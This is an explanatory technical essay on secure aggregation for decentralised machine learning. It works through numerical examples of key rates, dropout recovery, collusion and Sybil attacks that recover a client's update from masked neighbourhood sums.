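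In their example with five clients, only the updates of clients 1 and 2 need protection, and the largest group that might help an attacker consists of clients 2 and 5. Three random symbols are enough instead of four, and client 5 can send its update unmasked. Client 4 still needs a key, although its own update doesn't need protection, because otherwise client 3, helped by clients 2 and 5, could read client 4's update and subtract it from the sum to get client 1's.

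### Sparse networks need less randomness

D-PSGD on a sparse graph needs only neighbourhood sums. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation over Regular Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied graphs in which every client has the same degree d. It proved that the rates cannot be lower than 1, 1 and d, and that rings, prisms and fully connected networks reach this limit. As before, a client hears d messages and may learn one sum, so d − 1 symbols must stay hidden from it. Its own key adds one, which gives d.

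The total does not depend on the number of clients. A ring of 1,000 clients needs two random symbols per position, while a fully connected network of the same size needs 999.

The prism with six clients shows how the keys work. Clients 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, clients 4, 5 and 6 form another, and links join 1 to 4, 2 to 5 and 3 to 6. Arithmetic is modulo 5, and each update is 0 or 1 so that no sum of three can reach 5. The dealer draws three random numbers, N₁ = 2, N₂ = 4 and N₃ = 1, and combines them to make all six keys. Each client adds its neighbours' messages and twice its own key to get its neighbourhood sum.

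| Client | Neighbours | Key | Update | Message | Neighbours' messages + 2 × own key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | N₁ = 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, wraps to 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5 | N₂ = 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 + 1 + 4 + 8 = 16, wraps to 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 6 | N₃ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 8, wraps to 3 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 6 | −(2N₁ + N₂ + N₃) = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 12, wraps to 2 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6 | −(N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃) = 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 + 2 + 3 + 8 = 13, wraps to 3 |
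| 6 | 3, 4, 5 | −(N₁ + N₂ + 2N₃) = 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11, wraps to 1 |

For example, the updates of client 1's neighbours are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. Their keys add up to −2N₁, so client 1 cancels them by adding twice its own key. For client 4, the same calculation leaves −5 × (N₁ + N₂ + N₃), which is zero only because the arithmetic is modulo 5.

To see why client 1 learns nothing else, suppose that it multiplies its key by a and the messages from clients 2, 3 and 4 by b, c and e, and adds up the results. It gets

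b·x₂ + c·x₃ + e·x₄ + (a − 2e)·N₁ + (b − e)·N₂ + (c − e)·N₃.

Client 1 doesn't know N₂ or N₃, so it can use the result only if both cancel, which requires b = c = e. The updates then appear only as e × (x₂ + x₃ + x₄), a multiple of the sum it was supposed to get. Zhang and colleagues prove this formally. Given the sum and client 1's own key, the three messages contain at most two symbols of uncertainty. The masks account for both, so the messages reveal nothing more about the updates.

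### The price is collusion

The model for sparse graphs does not include colluders, and the scheme is fragile against them because it uses few random symbols. Suppose client 1 colludes with client 6, which it has no link to. From their two keys they calculate that N₂ + 2N₃ = 1. Client 1 then adds client 2's message to twice client 3's and subtracts 1, which gives x₂ + 2x₃ = 1. Since every update is 0 or 1, client 2 must have 1 and client 3 must have 0, and the sum of 2 then gives client 4's update as 1. The neighbourhood sums of clients 1 and 6 alone would not have shown whether the 1 belonged to client 3 or client 4.

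The problem is worse in a ring, where all the keys derive from two random numbers. Any two clients can pool their keys and work out everyone else's, unless they are directly opposite each other. In a ring of 1,000, client 1 could unmask both its neighbours with the help of a client 300 steps away. With pairwise keys, a client that far away could not help. A total key rate that stays constant as the network grows therefore suits only networks in which nobody colludes.

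### Which graphs allow it

In a ring, the keys of clients k − 1, k and k + 1 must satisfy

zₖ₋₁ + α·zₖ + zₖ₊₁ = 0,

where α is the number by which client k multiplies its own key. Any two adjacent keys therefore fix the next one, and so on round the ring. Take five clients, arithmetic that wraps at 11 and α = 4. If the dealer draws 2 and 5 for clients 1 and 2, client 3 must get 0, because 2 + 4 × 5 + 0 = 22, which wraps to 0. Client 4 then gets 6 and client 5 gets 9. The next key in the sequence would be 2 again, so the ring closes. With α = 1 the sequence would run 2, 5, 4, 2, 5 and continue with 4, which does not match client 1's key of 2.

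The same requirement applies to any graph. A graph's adjacency matrix has one row for each client, with a 1 in the column of each neighbour and 0 elsewhere. The clients' multipliers, which need not be equal, go on its diagonal. A list of keys works if multiplying the resulting matrix by it gives zero. These lists form the matrix's kernel, whose dimension is the number of keys that the dealer can choose freely. Security requires d independent random symbols, so the kernel must have dimension at least d. The keys in each neighbourhood must also be sufficiently independent of one another, or a client could cancel some masks without the others.

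Fully connected networks meet the condition easily. If every multiplier is 1, all the rows are identical, so the keys have to satisfy only one equation and the dealer can choose K − 1 of them freely. In other graphs, the links fix every entry off the diagonal, so the designer can adjust only the K multipliers, which may not be enough to make d rows redundant. In that case, no linear scheme of this kind with one-symbol messages and keys can both give every client the right sum and hide the updates.

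Zhang and colleagues suspect that some regular graphs fail, but they leave open which ones. They also leave open the minimum rates for graphs with unequal degrees, such as social networks. The proven cases also don't include the random regular graphs on which Biswas and colleagues tested CESAR.

### Why pairwise keys double the messages in a ring

The dealer's keys 2, 5, 0, 6 and 9 let five clients in a ring send one message each, whereas pairwise keys require two in any ring of that size or larger. The earlier example of a ring of five, completed for every client, looks like this, with wrapping at 100 and the masks s₁₃ = 45, s₁₄ = 81, s₂₄ = 64, s₂₅ = 33 and s₃₅ = 16:

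| Client | Update | Its two masked copies | Sum it obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 57 for client 2, 93 for client 5 | 63 + 75, wraps to 38 = 30 + 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 63 for client 1, 94 for client 3 | 57 + 80, wraps to 37 = 12 + 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 80 for client 2, 41 for client 4 | 94 + 76, wraps to 70 = 30 + 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 76 for client 3, 59 for client 5 | 41 + 92, wraps to 33 = 25 + 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 75 for client 1, 92 for client 4 | 93 + 59, wraps to 52 = 12 + 40 |

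Client 1 also overhears 94 and 92, but it has neither of the masks in them, s₂₄ and s₃₅.

Zhang and colleagues prove that client 2's message must be at least as long as two copies of its update. The proof has to rule out cleverer combinations than adding both masks to one message. Suppose that client 1 already knew client 2's update. Before receiving client 2's message, it must know nothing about client 5's update, or the scheme would be insecure. Afterwards it has the sum, so it must know client 5's update completely. The part of the message that provides this information must therefore be at least as long as an update. Apart from what client 1 already knows, that part depends only on s₂₅, the key that clients 2 and 5 share. By the same argument, client 3 needs a part at least as long that depends only on s₂₄. The two keys are independent, so the parts cannot overlap, and the message must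 be at least twice as long as an update.

A dealer avoids this by making the keys depend on one another, but this saves less traffic than it seems to. The dealer could send short seeds to two clients of the ring. Every other key is a mixture of those two clients' keys, so a client that computed its own key from the seeds would know every key in the network. The dealer must therefore send the remaining keys in full, with new ones for each round. One broadcast and one delivered key take about as much traffic as two masked copies, although the keys can be sent in advance.

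### What the models leave out

These results cover a single sum, but training needs a new sum with fresh keys in every round. The paper on rings treats the communication needed to agree on pairwise keys as negligible because clients reuse the keys across rounds. That works only if clients use the keys as seeds to generate fresh masks, and the paper's perfect secrecy then no longer applies.

The updates in these models are whole numbers, so clients have to round their parameters first, as in the server protocol. The proofs of the lower limits also assume that every value of an update is equally likely and that the clients' updates are independent. Masking protects updates even without these assumptions, but real updates can be compressed, unlike those in the proofs. The sparsified scheme of Tang and colleagues can therefore use about half a gradient of traffic per client in a round without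 contradicting the minimum message rate of 1.

All the clients are honest-but-curious, and every broadcast arrives. If clients may drop out, they need a second round of messages. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the minimum length of those messages.

The broadcast assumption matters most for the fully connected network. Over the internet, a client must send nine copies of a message to reach nine others, so the optimal scheme for ten clients takes 90 transmissions, in addition to delivering the keys. *The Capacity of Interactive Secure Summation* (Sun, 2026) assumes neither broadcasting nor keys held in advance. Every message travels over a private link between two clients, and Sun counts all of them, including those that distribute randomness. But the clients may exchange messages over several rounds, each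 depending on the last.

For protection against a single curious client, the best method is a chain. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the updates 12, 30 and 25, client 4 needs their sum, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Client 4 sends client 1 a random number, 45. Client 1 adds its update and passes on 57, client 2 passes on 87, and client 3 returns 112, which wraps to 12. Client 4 subtracts 45 and gets −33, which wraps to 67, the correct sum. Clients 1, 2 and 3 each receive only a random number, because client 4 chose 45 at random. If clients 1 and 3 collude, however, they can subtract the 57 that client 1 sent from the 87 that client 3 received and get client 2's update.

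For coalitions of up to T clients, now counting all their members, Sun proves that the minimum is K(K − 1) / (K − T) transmitted symbols per symbol of the sum if one client needs the result, and K − 1 more if everyone does. If all ten clients in a group need the result, they need 18 without any protection, because nine can send their updates to the tenth and receive the total back. Protection against one curious client raises this to 19, and protection against eight colluders raises it to 54, still well below the 90 of the broadcast scheme. These minimums hold only if every two clients are linked and nobody drops out. Dropouts matter more here because the running sum is lost if a client stops in the middle of a chain.

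## What happens when a client disappears in the middle of a round?

Masks cancel only if every client that agreed on one also sends its message. Take the ring of five clients again, with the updates 12, 30, 25, 40 and 8 and arithmetic that wraps at 100. Suppose client 3 agrees on its masks and then loses its connection before it sends anything. Its neighbours, clients 2 and 4, each receive one message instead of two:

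| Receiver | Sum it needs | What arrives | Mask left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 2 | 12 + 25 = 37 | 57 from client 1 | 45, shared by clients 1 and 3 |
| Client 4 | 25 + 8 = 33 | 92 from client 5 | −16, shared by clients 3 and 5 |

Client 2 can't work out client 1's update from the 57 while the mask of 45 is still in it. If client 1 revealed the 45, client 2 could subtract it and get client 1's update, 12. In a ring, a receiver that loses a neighbour has to skip the round.

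If a receiver has three neighbours and one disappears, the round can be repaired as in the server protocol. Once the leftover masks are removed, the receiver still has a sum of two updates.

Receivers in denser networks miss messages more often, however. If each client has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out of a round, 19 per cent of receivers with two neighbours miss at least one message, compared with 47 per cent of those with six neighbours and 72 per cent of those with twelve. Zero-sum offsets are even more fragile, because they cancel only in the total of the whole network. In the ring of four with the values 5, 9, 2 and 8, if client 3 disappears after exchanging its random numbers, the other three masked values add up to 54, which wraps to 14. Everybody therefore gets 14 instead of 22, the true sum of the three remaining values.

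### Nobody keeps the list of survivors

To remove leftover masks, the survivors have to agree on whose masks they are. This is easy with a server, which can keep track of who has dropped out, as in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues. In the system of *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026), the server listens for regular signals from each client. When a client's signals stop, the server asks the survivors only for the seeds they shared with that client. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which the server announces who is missing, and the survivors send correction messages until it tells them to stop. Each survivor sends S + 1 messages, where S is the number of clients that actually dropped out.

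Without a server, each client can detect only which messages reached it. In *UnlinkableDFL* (2026), a decentralised system, clients keep their own lists of peers and remove any that stop acknowledging messages. The lists may differ, but this does little harm because the system hides who sent each fragment of a model instead of masking the contents. Losing one fragment therefore doesn't make the others unusable, and a client keeps its own values for any part of the model it doesn't receive.

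Masked sums tolerate dropouts less well. Suppose ten fully connected clients use the recovery method of the 2017 protocol, where any six pieces restore a secret. Client 3's masked update reaches five of the others before its connection fails. Those five think that client 3 took part, so they release their pieces of its private seed. The other four think that it dropped out, so they release their pieces of its key. Neither group has six pieces, so nobody can finish the sum. Lowering the threshold to four would be worse, because the clients could then restore both secrets and read client 3's update, even though nobody cheated.

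Protocols from distributed computing let clients agree on one list. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) uses such a protocol to replace the server in a fully connected network with synchronous rounds, where clients may otherwise receive different sets of updates. In D-PSGD, only the neighbours of one receiver have to agree, so the receiver could draw up the list for them. But it could then fake a dropout to expose a victim, as a server can.

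### Three protocols based on secret sharing

*Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (Ghavamipour, Zhao and Turkmen, 2024) adapts three recovery methods from federated learning. It assumes that every client in a group has a link to every other, and that a minority of clients are honest-but-curious and may collude. All three methods use Shamir's secret sharing, but they differ in what the clients split into pieces.

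In PPDL-NV, each client splits its whole model. Suppose three clients hold 12, 30 and 25, and any two pieces restore a secret. Each client picks a random line that passes through its value at x = 0, and gives client j the line's value at x = j:

| Sender | Line | Piece for client 1 | Piece for client 2 | Piece for client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 12 + 3x | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| Client 2 | 30 + 5x | 35 | 40 | 45 |
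| Client 3 | 25 + 2x | 27 | 29 | 31 |
| Total | 67 + 10x | 77 | 87 | 97 |

Each client broadcasts its total. Any two totals determine the line 67 + 10x, whose constant term, 67, is the sum of the updates. If client 3 disappears after handing out its pieces, the other two can still recover 67, which includes client 3's update, without having to remove leftover masks.

The method fails if client 3 disappears halfway through sending its shares. If its share of 27 reaches client 1 but its share of 29 doesn't reach client 2, client 2's total is 58. The line through 77 and 58 gives 96 at x = 0, which is neither the sum with client 3 (67) nor the sum without it (42). Ghavamipour and colleagues describe dropouts before a client has shared its update with anyone or after it has shared it with everyone, but not this case.

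PPDL-NV is also slow because it treats every parameter as a separate secret. Packing several parameters into one piece makes it faster, but restoring them then takes more pieces.

In PPDL-LWE, each client splits only a short secret, from which it computes a long mask. Each client multiplies the same public table of random numbers by its own secret, adds a small random error to each entry of the product, and uses the result as its mask. Security depends on the learning with errors problem, which is to tell these masks from random numbers without knowing the secret. Cryptographers believe this is hard even for quantum computers.

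In a toy version with one parameter, the table entry is 7, the clients' secrets are 4, 2 and 5, and their errors are 1, −1 and 1. So their masks are 29, 13 and 36, and they send 41, 43 and 61, which add up to 145. From the pieces, the clients restore only the sum of the secrets, 11. They subtract 7 × 11 = 77 and get 68, which is the true sum, 67, plus the total error, 1. A real secret needs at least 710 numbers, but it doesn't have to grow with the model. The errors stay in the result and provide differential privacy, but they make the result somewhat less accurate.

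PPDL-PW adapts the recovery method of the 2017 protocol. Clients use pairwise masks, and each splits its private Diffie-Hellman key among the others so that they can rebuild it if that client disappears. The printed algorithm includes the private mask that protects late messages in the 2017 protocol but never removes it, and the accompanying formula leaves it out. Without this mask, anyone with a copy of the missing client's message can read it once the key is known. The other clients are likely to have a copy, because the text describes recovery for a client that vanishes after sending its masked update. Clients create new keys every round, so the rebuilt key exposes only one update.

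The measurements show what each choice costs:

| | PPDL-NV | PPDL-LWE | PPDL-PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a client splits | Every parameter | A short secret vector | Its private key |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, 50 clients (74.46% unprotected) | 73.98% | 62.12% | 73.90% |
| Seconds per round, 1,000 clients, 50,000 parameters | 695 | 16 | 0.7 without dropouts, 49.5 with 30% |
| Seconds per round, 1 million parameters, no dropouts | 761 | about 0.7 | 0.8 |
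| Seconds per round, 1 million parameters, 30% dropouts | 984 | about 0.7 | 11 |

PPDL-LWE is hardly affected by dropouts, but it loses 12 percentage points of accuracy for a weak privacy guarantee. Its ε is 11.31, so changing one record can change the probability of an observation by a factor of up to about 80,000. PPDL-PW keeps the accuracy and is fast when nobody drops out. In that case, its time stayed at 0.71 seconds as the number of clients rose from 10 to 1,000. This is surprising because each client has to generate a mask for every other client, and the paper's complexity estimate grows with the number of clients.

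These computing times were measured on a cluster and are weak evidence of performance on a real network. With 1,000 clients, PPDL-LWE and PPDL-PW both require each client to send its complete masked model to the other 999. The data were also evenly mixed.

### How short the repair can be

In May 2026, Li and colleagues calculated the minimum communication needed to recover from dropouts in a fully connected network where clients receive keys in advance and broadcast in two rounds. They assume that at least U clients remain until the end and that a curious client may collude with up to T others. If U is at most T + 1, no scheme can work. Otherwise, each client has to send at least as much data as one full update in the first round, the same as without dropouts, and at least 1/(U − T − 1) of that amount in the second.

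If at least seven clients remain, protection against three colluders requires a second message a third as long as an update. Protection against five requires a full-length message, and protection against six is impossible. These limits don't depend on the total number of clients.

Secure aggregation is impossible when a curious client and its colluders number at least U, because they can then act as all the survivors. They hold enough keys to unmask the sum for any list of survivors. For example, they could unmask the sum for clients 1 to 9, then for clients 1 to 8, and subtract to get client 9's update. A similar argument gives the length of the second message. A client can count on U − 1 messages from others, of which T may come from its colluders. Those T must not help it unmask anything, so the other U − T − 1 must carry all the information needed to remove a mask of the same length as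 the update.

Zhao and Sun proved in *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2021) that, with a server, the number of surviving clients U only has to exceed the number of colluding clients T, and each survivor's second message can be as small as 1/(U − T) the size of an update. Without a server, the same protection requires one more survivor, because the party that unmasks the sum is also a client.

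Four clients with U = 3 and T = 0 show how a scheme reaches the limit. Each update has two entries, and arithmetic wraps at the prime 101. For every client, the dealer draws two mask numbers, a and b, and a spare number, c. A client gets its own a and b, plus one piece of every client's three numbers:

- client 1 gets a + b + c
- client 2 gets a + 2b + 3c
- client 3 gets a + 4b + 9c
- client 4 gets a + 8b + 27c

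Each client broadcasts its masked update except client 3, which disappears first. Each remaining client then adds up its pieces for clients 1, 2 and 4 and broadcasts the total.

| Client | Update | Mask (a, b) | Spare c | First broadcast | Second broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 5 | 45, 20 | 7 | 57, 25 | 77 |
| 2 | 30, 9 | 81, 33 | 10 | 10, 42 | 85 |
| 4 | 40, 8 | 64, 16 | 3 | 3, 24 | 70 |
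| Sum | 82, 22 | 89, 69 | 20 | 70, 91 | |

For example, client 1 calculates (45 + 20 + 7) + (81 + 33 + 10) + (64 + 16 + 3) = 279, which wraps to 77. The three second broadcasts give three equations for the sums of a, b and c, whose solution is 89, 69 and 20. Subtracting 89 and 69 from the summed first broadcasts, 70 and 91, leaves 82 (after wrapping) and 22, the correct sum. Each second broadcast is one number for an update of two numbers, which matches the minimum ratio of 1/(3 − 0 − 1) = 1/2.

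If client 3's first broadcast arrives late, its update stays hidden, because no survivor has released a piece of client 3's mask. The scheme therefore needs no private second mask, but all the survivors must use the same list. Li and colleagues assume that each client either receives what it needs to work out the list or stays silent. If client 2 had counted client 3 as present, its second broadcast would not match the other two survivors' broadcasts. If the clients then repeated the second round with the other list, the two sums would differ by exactly client 3's update.

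The keys are also long. In the example, each client holds six key numbers for an update of two numbers, and it needs new keys every round. Li and colleagues leave sparse networks, where D-PSGD normally runs, to future work.

### Giving up part of a round

A receiver can also leave out the damaged part of a sum. The version of CESAR described earlier had no procedure for dropouts, but Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) offer two in *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning*. In the simpler one, a receiver that misses a neighbour's message skips the round and keeps its own model. With six neighbours and a dropout rate of 10 per cent, a client would skip almost half its rounds.

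The other response discards only the parameters that the missing neighbour had selected. In the earlier example, clients 1, 2 and 3 chose the positions {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. If client 3 disappears after the prestep, its masks stay in position 1, where the receiver adds 38 and 44 and gets 82 instead of 37. Position 2 has no mask from client 3, so its total is still correct. The receiver keeps its own value at position 1 and uses the total at position 2. It needs the missing client's selection to know which positions to discard, so clients now also send their lists of positions to their direct neighbours.

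If the six neighbours each selected 34 per cent of the positions independently, a 10 per cent dropout rate would spoil about 19 per cent of the positions per round on average. Nobody rebuilds a mask, so a late message reveals nothing.

Biswas and colleagues tested this response on evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data with 48 clients, each with six neighbours, using TopK selection. In every round, each client had a fixed probability of crashing at the worst moment, after agreeing on masks but before sending its model. Crashed clients rejoined in the next round.

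| Dropout rate | Highest accuracy | Data exchanged | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.42% | 11.58 GB | 4 h 23 min |
| 10% | 72.06% | 11.19 GB | 5 h 4 min |
| 20% | 71.51% | 10.34 GB | 5 h 18 min |

Traffic fell despite the extra lists because crashed clients sent no models. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the experiment did not include skipped rounds, so it doesn't show how much the finer method gains.

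The crashes were also simulated, and the program told the neighbours about each one directly, so the running times leave out the timeout that real clients would have to wait for. Biswas and colleagues assume a synchronous network, in which messages have a known maximum delay and a timeout is never wrong. On the open internet, a timeout can mistake a slow client for a crashed one. If client 1 gives up on a slow client 3 and omits the mask they share, while client 3 still includes it, the receiver averages a random number into its model.

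Leftover noise of limited size does less damage than a leftover wrapping mask. Sabater and colleagues describe how clients in GOPA can undo the noise they shared with a client that dropped out. If they don't, the average is inaccurate but not meaningless. In the earlier example with 10,000 clients and random partners, one missing client would leave about 40 noise terms, each with a standard deviation of 34.7. This adds an error of about 0.02 to the average, compared with 0.006 from the permanent noise. Many dropouts would make the result useless.

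Sabater and colleagues designed IncA to reduce this damage. If the client that injects its value of 12 as 23, −24, 25 and −12 disappears after the second number, it has contributed −1. The sum is off by 13, but no other client holds noise that the missing numbers would have cancelled.

### Phones that come and go

*P4L* (Arapakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) does not use a fixed group. The system is for nearby phones that connect over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi Direct, without a server or an internet connection. It uses additively homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone add a number to an encrypted one without decrypting it.

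Suppose phones A, B and C hold the values 12, 30 and 25. Phone A starts a group, which the paper calls a synergy, by encrypting 12 with its own public key and sending the result to B. B adds 30 and sends an encrypted 42 to C. C adds 25 and returns an encrypted 67 to A. A decrypts it, divides by three and sends everyone the average, with a proof that it decrypted correctly.

Each phone picks the next one from those in range, so nobody has to know in advance who will take part. After passing the message on, a phone sends a short beacon to the phone before it. If the beacon doesn't arrive within a set time, the earlier phone assumes the next one has gone and passes the message to another phone. After several failed attempts, it returns the message to A, which has the decryption key, and the group finishes with fewer members, but never with only two. The encrypted running total is complete at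 every step, so the group has nothing to repair when a phone disappears. Only the loss of A stops the round for everyone.

In simulations with 1,000 phones, each holding an even mix of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, P4L matched federated learning at about 47 per cent accuracy, while training on the pooled data reached 58 per cent. On three Android phones, it used less than 3 mAh of battery. The simulations varied the group size, the mix of data, the encryption and the share of malicious phones, but not how often phones disappear.

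P4L assumes that phones do not collude. If A and C did, C could return B's encrypted 42 to A without adding anything, and A could subtract its own 12 to get B's update. A lost beacon could also expose an update, even without collusion. Suppose C passes the encrypted 67 to a fourth phone, D, which adds 40 and returns 107 to A. If D's beacon to C gets lost and C finds no replacement, C sends its 67 to A to close the group. A can then decrypt both totals and subtract one from the other to get D's update.

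## Can an attacker with several identities get around the masks?

Every protocol so far is safe only while the number of colluding clients stays below some limit. Such a limit offers little protection against a Sybil attack, in which one person adds as many clients as they like. In secure aggregation, the attacker uses these extra identities to arrange sums from which it can work out the victim's update. Removing the server removes the party best placed to carry out the attack, but it also lets any client try it with far fewer identities.

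### Fake clients in a server's round

Bonawitz and colleagues point out that without a public-key infrastructure, a malicious server in their 2017 protocol could pose as all the other clients to one victim, collect every piece of the victim's secrets and read its update. The infrastructure is a bulletin board where each party can register a signing key only for itself, so the server can't impersonate a registered client. With 1,000 clients and a threshold of 667 pieces, the protocol then withstands a malicious server helped by up to 333 clients.

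The register ties each key to an identity, but it doesn't show that different identities belong to different people. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes attacks that use this gap. The server registers its own clients during setup and later picks them for the victim's round. In a round of 1,000, 667 fake clients would hold enough pieces to rebuild the secrets of the other 333. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a simpler attack, in which the server puts the victim in a round with 999 devices that it controls. If those devices all send zeros, the sum is the victim's update, even though the cryptography works as designed. According to the same paper, earlier work had shown that an attacker can insert any number of fake devices into real federated systems.

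Gilbert thinks that having a third party choose the clients wouldn't solve the problem, because the server could bribe or impersonate the third party. Even an honest third party that checked every identity couldn't tell which clients were secretly working for the server. Gilbert concludes that secure aggregation can't withstand a fully malicious server unless the clients trust somebody else. Gilbert suggests that decentralised learning might be safe from such attacks because "no individual entity would be able to control client participation or communication", but had found no secure aggregation protocol for decentralised learning on which to test the idea.

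In D-PSGD with masked neighbourhood sums, each receiver acts as the server for its own neighbours, so each sum covers only a few nodes. An attacker therefore needs to control who takes part in only one or two neighbourhoods, not the whole network. In an open network, it can do that by joining more than once and choosing its own links.

### Why clients can't count the people behind the identities

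Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that clients can't solve this among themselves. The paper distinguishes an entity, such as a person or a computer, from the identities it presents to others, such as public keys. It assumes very favourable conditions, in which every message reaches everybody and any two participants can set up a private channel. A client that knows the others only through their messages then has three ways to judge a new identity. It can ask a trusted authority, test the identity itself, or rely on identities it has already accepted.

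A test can show that two identities belong to two entities only if one entity couldn't pass it for both. For example, the client could require each identity to answer quickly, store a large amount of random data, or solve a computing puzzle. In the puzzle, each identity receives a random number and has to find data to attach to it so that a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, gives an output ending in a given number of zeros. With 20 binary zeros, finding an answer takes about a million hash calculations, while checking it takes one.

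Even with such tests, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest client that has to pass can present ρ identities. If a phone must be able to solve the puzzle in a minute, a machine a hundred times faster can pose as a hundred phones. All identities have to take the test at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can use one machine to pass it for one identity after another, without limit.

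Relying on accepted identities to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If clients admit anyone vouched for by q accepted identities, an attacker who controls q of them can add an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with the resources of one ordinary client can gain extra identities if the honest clients test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest clients and q = 10, it can present a different identity to each of 100 groups of ten clients in turn, and end up with 100 identities that each have ten honest clients to vouch for them.

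Douceur concludes that without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under three conditions. All participants must have nearly equal resources, they must all test all identities at the same time, and admission must require more vouchers than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. The authority can be implicit. For example, a system that tells computers apart by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses, and a change in their allocation practices can undermine the system. The argument assumes that participants know one another only through messages, so ten hospitals whose staff have met are in a better position than ten thousand strangers.

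### Surrounding a victim

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 are the neighbours of one receiver, hold the updates 12, 30 and 25, and use the masks from the first example, 45, 81 and 64. Client 1 is the victim and sends 38. If the attacker controls clients 2 and 3 as well as the receiver, it knows both masks on the victim's message. It calculates 38 − 45 − 81 = −88, which wraps to 12. It could also set the updates of clients 2 and 3 to zero and read 12 directly from the total, without subtracting the masks itself.

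To get around the masks, an attacker has to control one receiver and all of that receiver's neighbours except the victim. The victim's other neighbours can all be honest. With zero-sum offsets, the attacker has to control all of the victim's neighbours instead.

### Subtracting one correct sum from another

Pasquini and colleagues found an attack that needs only two identities. The attacker gives one of them the same neighbours as the other, minus the victim:

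| Attacker's identity | Its neighbours | Sum it receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Victim (12), client 2 (30), client 3 (25) | 67 |
| B | Client 2 (30), client 3 (25) | 55 |
| Difference | Victim | 12 |

Clients 2 and 3 are honest here, and all the masks cancel as they should. The attacker needs no prior knowledge about the victim and can pick the other clients freely. B doesn't need a link to the victim. Apart from posing as two clients, the attacker follows the protocol.

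In a fully connected network, A and B have the same neighbours, so both would get 67 from the other three. B pretends that the victim has dropped out. If the protocol can recover from real dropouts, the honest clients help B remove the masks they shared with the victim, and B gets 55. This works if the protocol can finish with one client fewer. The clients could prevent it by agreeing on a single list of survivors, but if they vote on the list, the attacker gets one vote per identity. CESAR, the protocol of Biswas and colleagues, doesn't have this weakness, because its clients never reveal a mask.

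Computing the sum more securely doesn't stop this attack. Verifiable aggregation lets a receiver check that its total is correct, but both totals in the example are correct. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, can add up the updates without the computer's owner seeing them, but it must still give both receivers the totals they are entitled to. The update leaks only when the attacker subtracts one total from the other, after the protocol has ended. Pasquini and colleagues therefore expect the attack to work with any aggregation protocol.

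Clients 2 and 3 might notice that A's and B's neighbourhoods differ by a single client, because masking requires them to know A's and B's other neighbours. They could refuse to serve two such receivers, but an attacker with a third identity could get around that rule. If its three identities receive the sums of clients 1 and 2 (42), clients 1 and 3 (37) and clients 2 and 3 (55), any two of the neighbourhoods differ by two clients. The attacker adds the first two sums, subtracts the third and halves the result to get client 1's value, (42 + 37 − 55) / 2 = 12. Pasquini and colleagues call for more research on secure aggregation that takes the topology into account.

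### How many identities it takes

The small neighbourhoods of D-PSGD make clients cheap to attack:

| Setting | What the attacker does | Identities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Server round of 1,000 clients | Fills the round with its own clients | 999 |
| Server round of 1,000 clients, threshold 667 | Rebuilds the victim's secrets from the pieces its clients hold | 667 |
| Neighbourhood sums, degree 6 | Takes the place of a receiver and five of its neighbours | 6 |
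| Zero-sum offsets, degree 6 | Takes the places of all the victim's neighbours | 6 |
| Neighbourhood sums, any degree | Subtracts two sums | 2, or 3 if every client must have the same degree |

The attacker must also be the server in the first two rows, but can be any participant in the others. In the last row, the third identity takes the victim's place among B's neighbours, so that B has as many neighbours as A and the attacker knows the extra update.

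The number of identities an attacker needs in a decentralised network doesn't depend on the network's size. Six are enough to surround a client of degree 6, whether the network has a hundred clients or a million. Adding links increases the number needed to surround a victim, to 25 at degree 25, but doesn't increase the number needed for subtraction.

### What CESAR's protection against collusion covers

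CESAR guards against collusion with the masking requirement s, the minimum number of masks on every value. Biswas and colleagues prove that s = k protects against k colluders. One of the colluders has to be the receiver, and the other k − 1 know at most k − 1 of the masks, so at least one mask remains that the victim shares with an honest client.

The number of colluding clients is usually unknown, so Biswas and colleagues also simulated what happens when s is lower than that number. For each value of s, they drew 250,000 random networks of 100 clients, 15 of them colluding, with 25 neighbours per client. They counted an honest client as at risk if it had a link to a colluder with at least s colluding neighbours, because the colluders might then know all the masks on one of the honest client's parameters. With s = 9, the probability that at least one client was at risk was 1.45 per cent.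 With s = 13 or more, no client was at risk in any of the networks.

These results are what we would expect by chance. Of the 99 other clients, 14 are colluders, so a colluder with 25 neighbours has on average 3.5 colluders among them. The probability that a given colluder has nine or more is about 0.1 per cent, and the probability that at least one of the 15 does is about 1.5 per cent. For 13 or more, the same calculation gives about 1.5 in 10 million networks, so 250,000 draws would almost certainly not include one.

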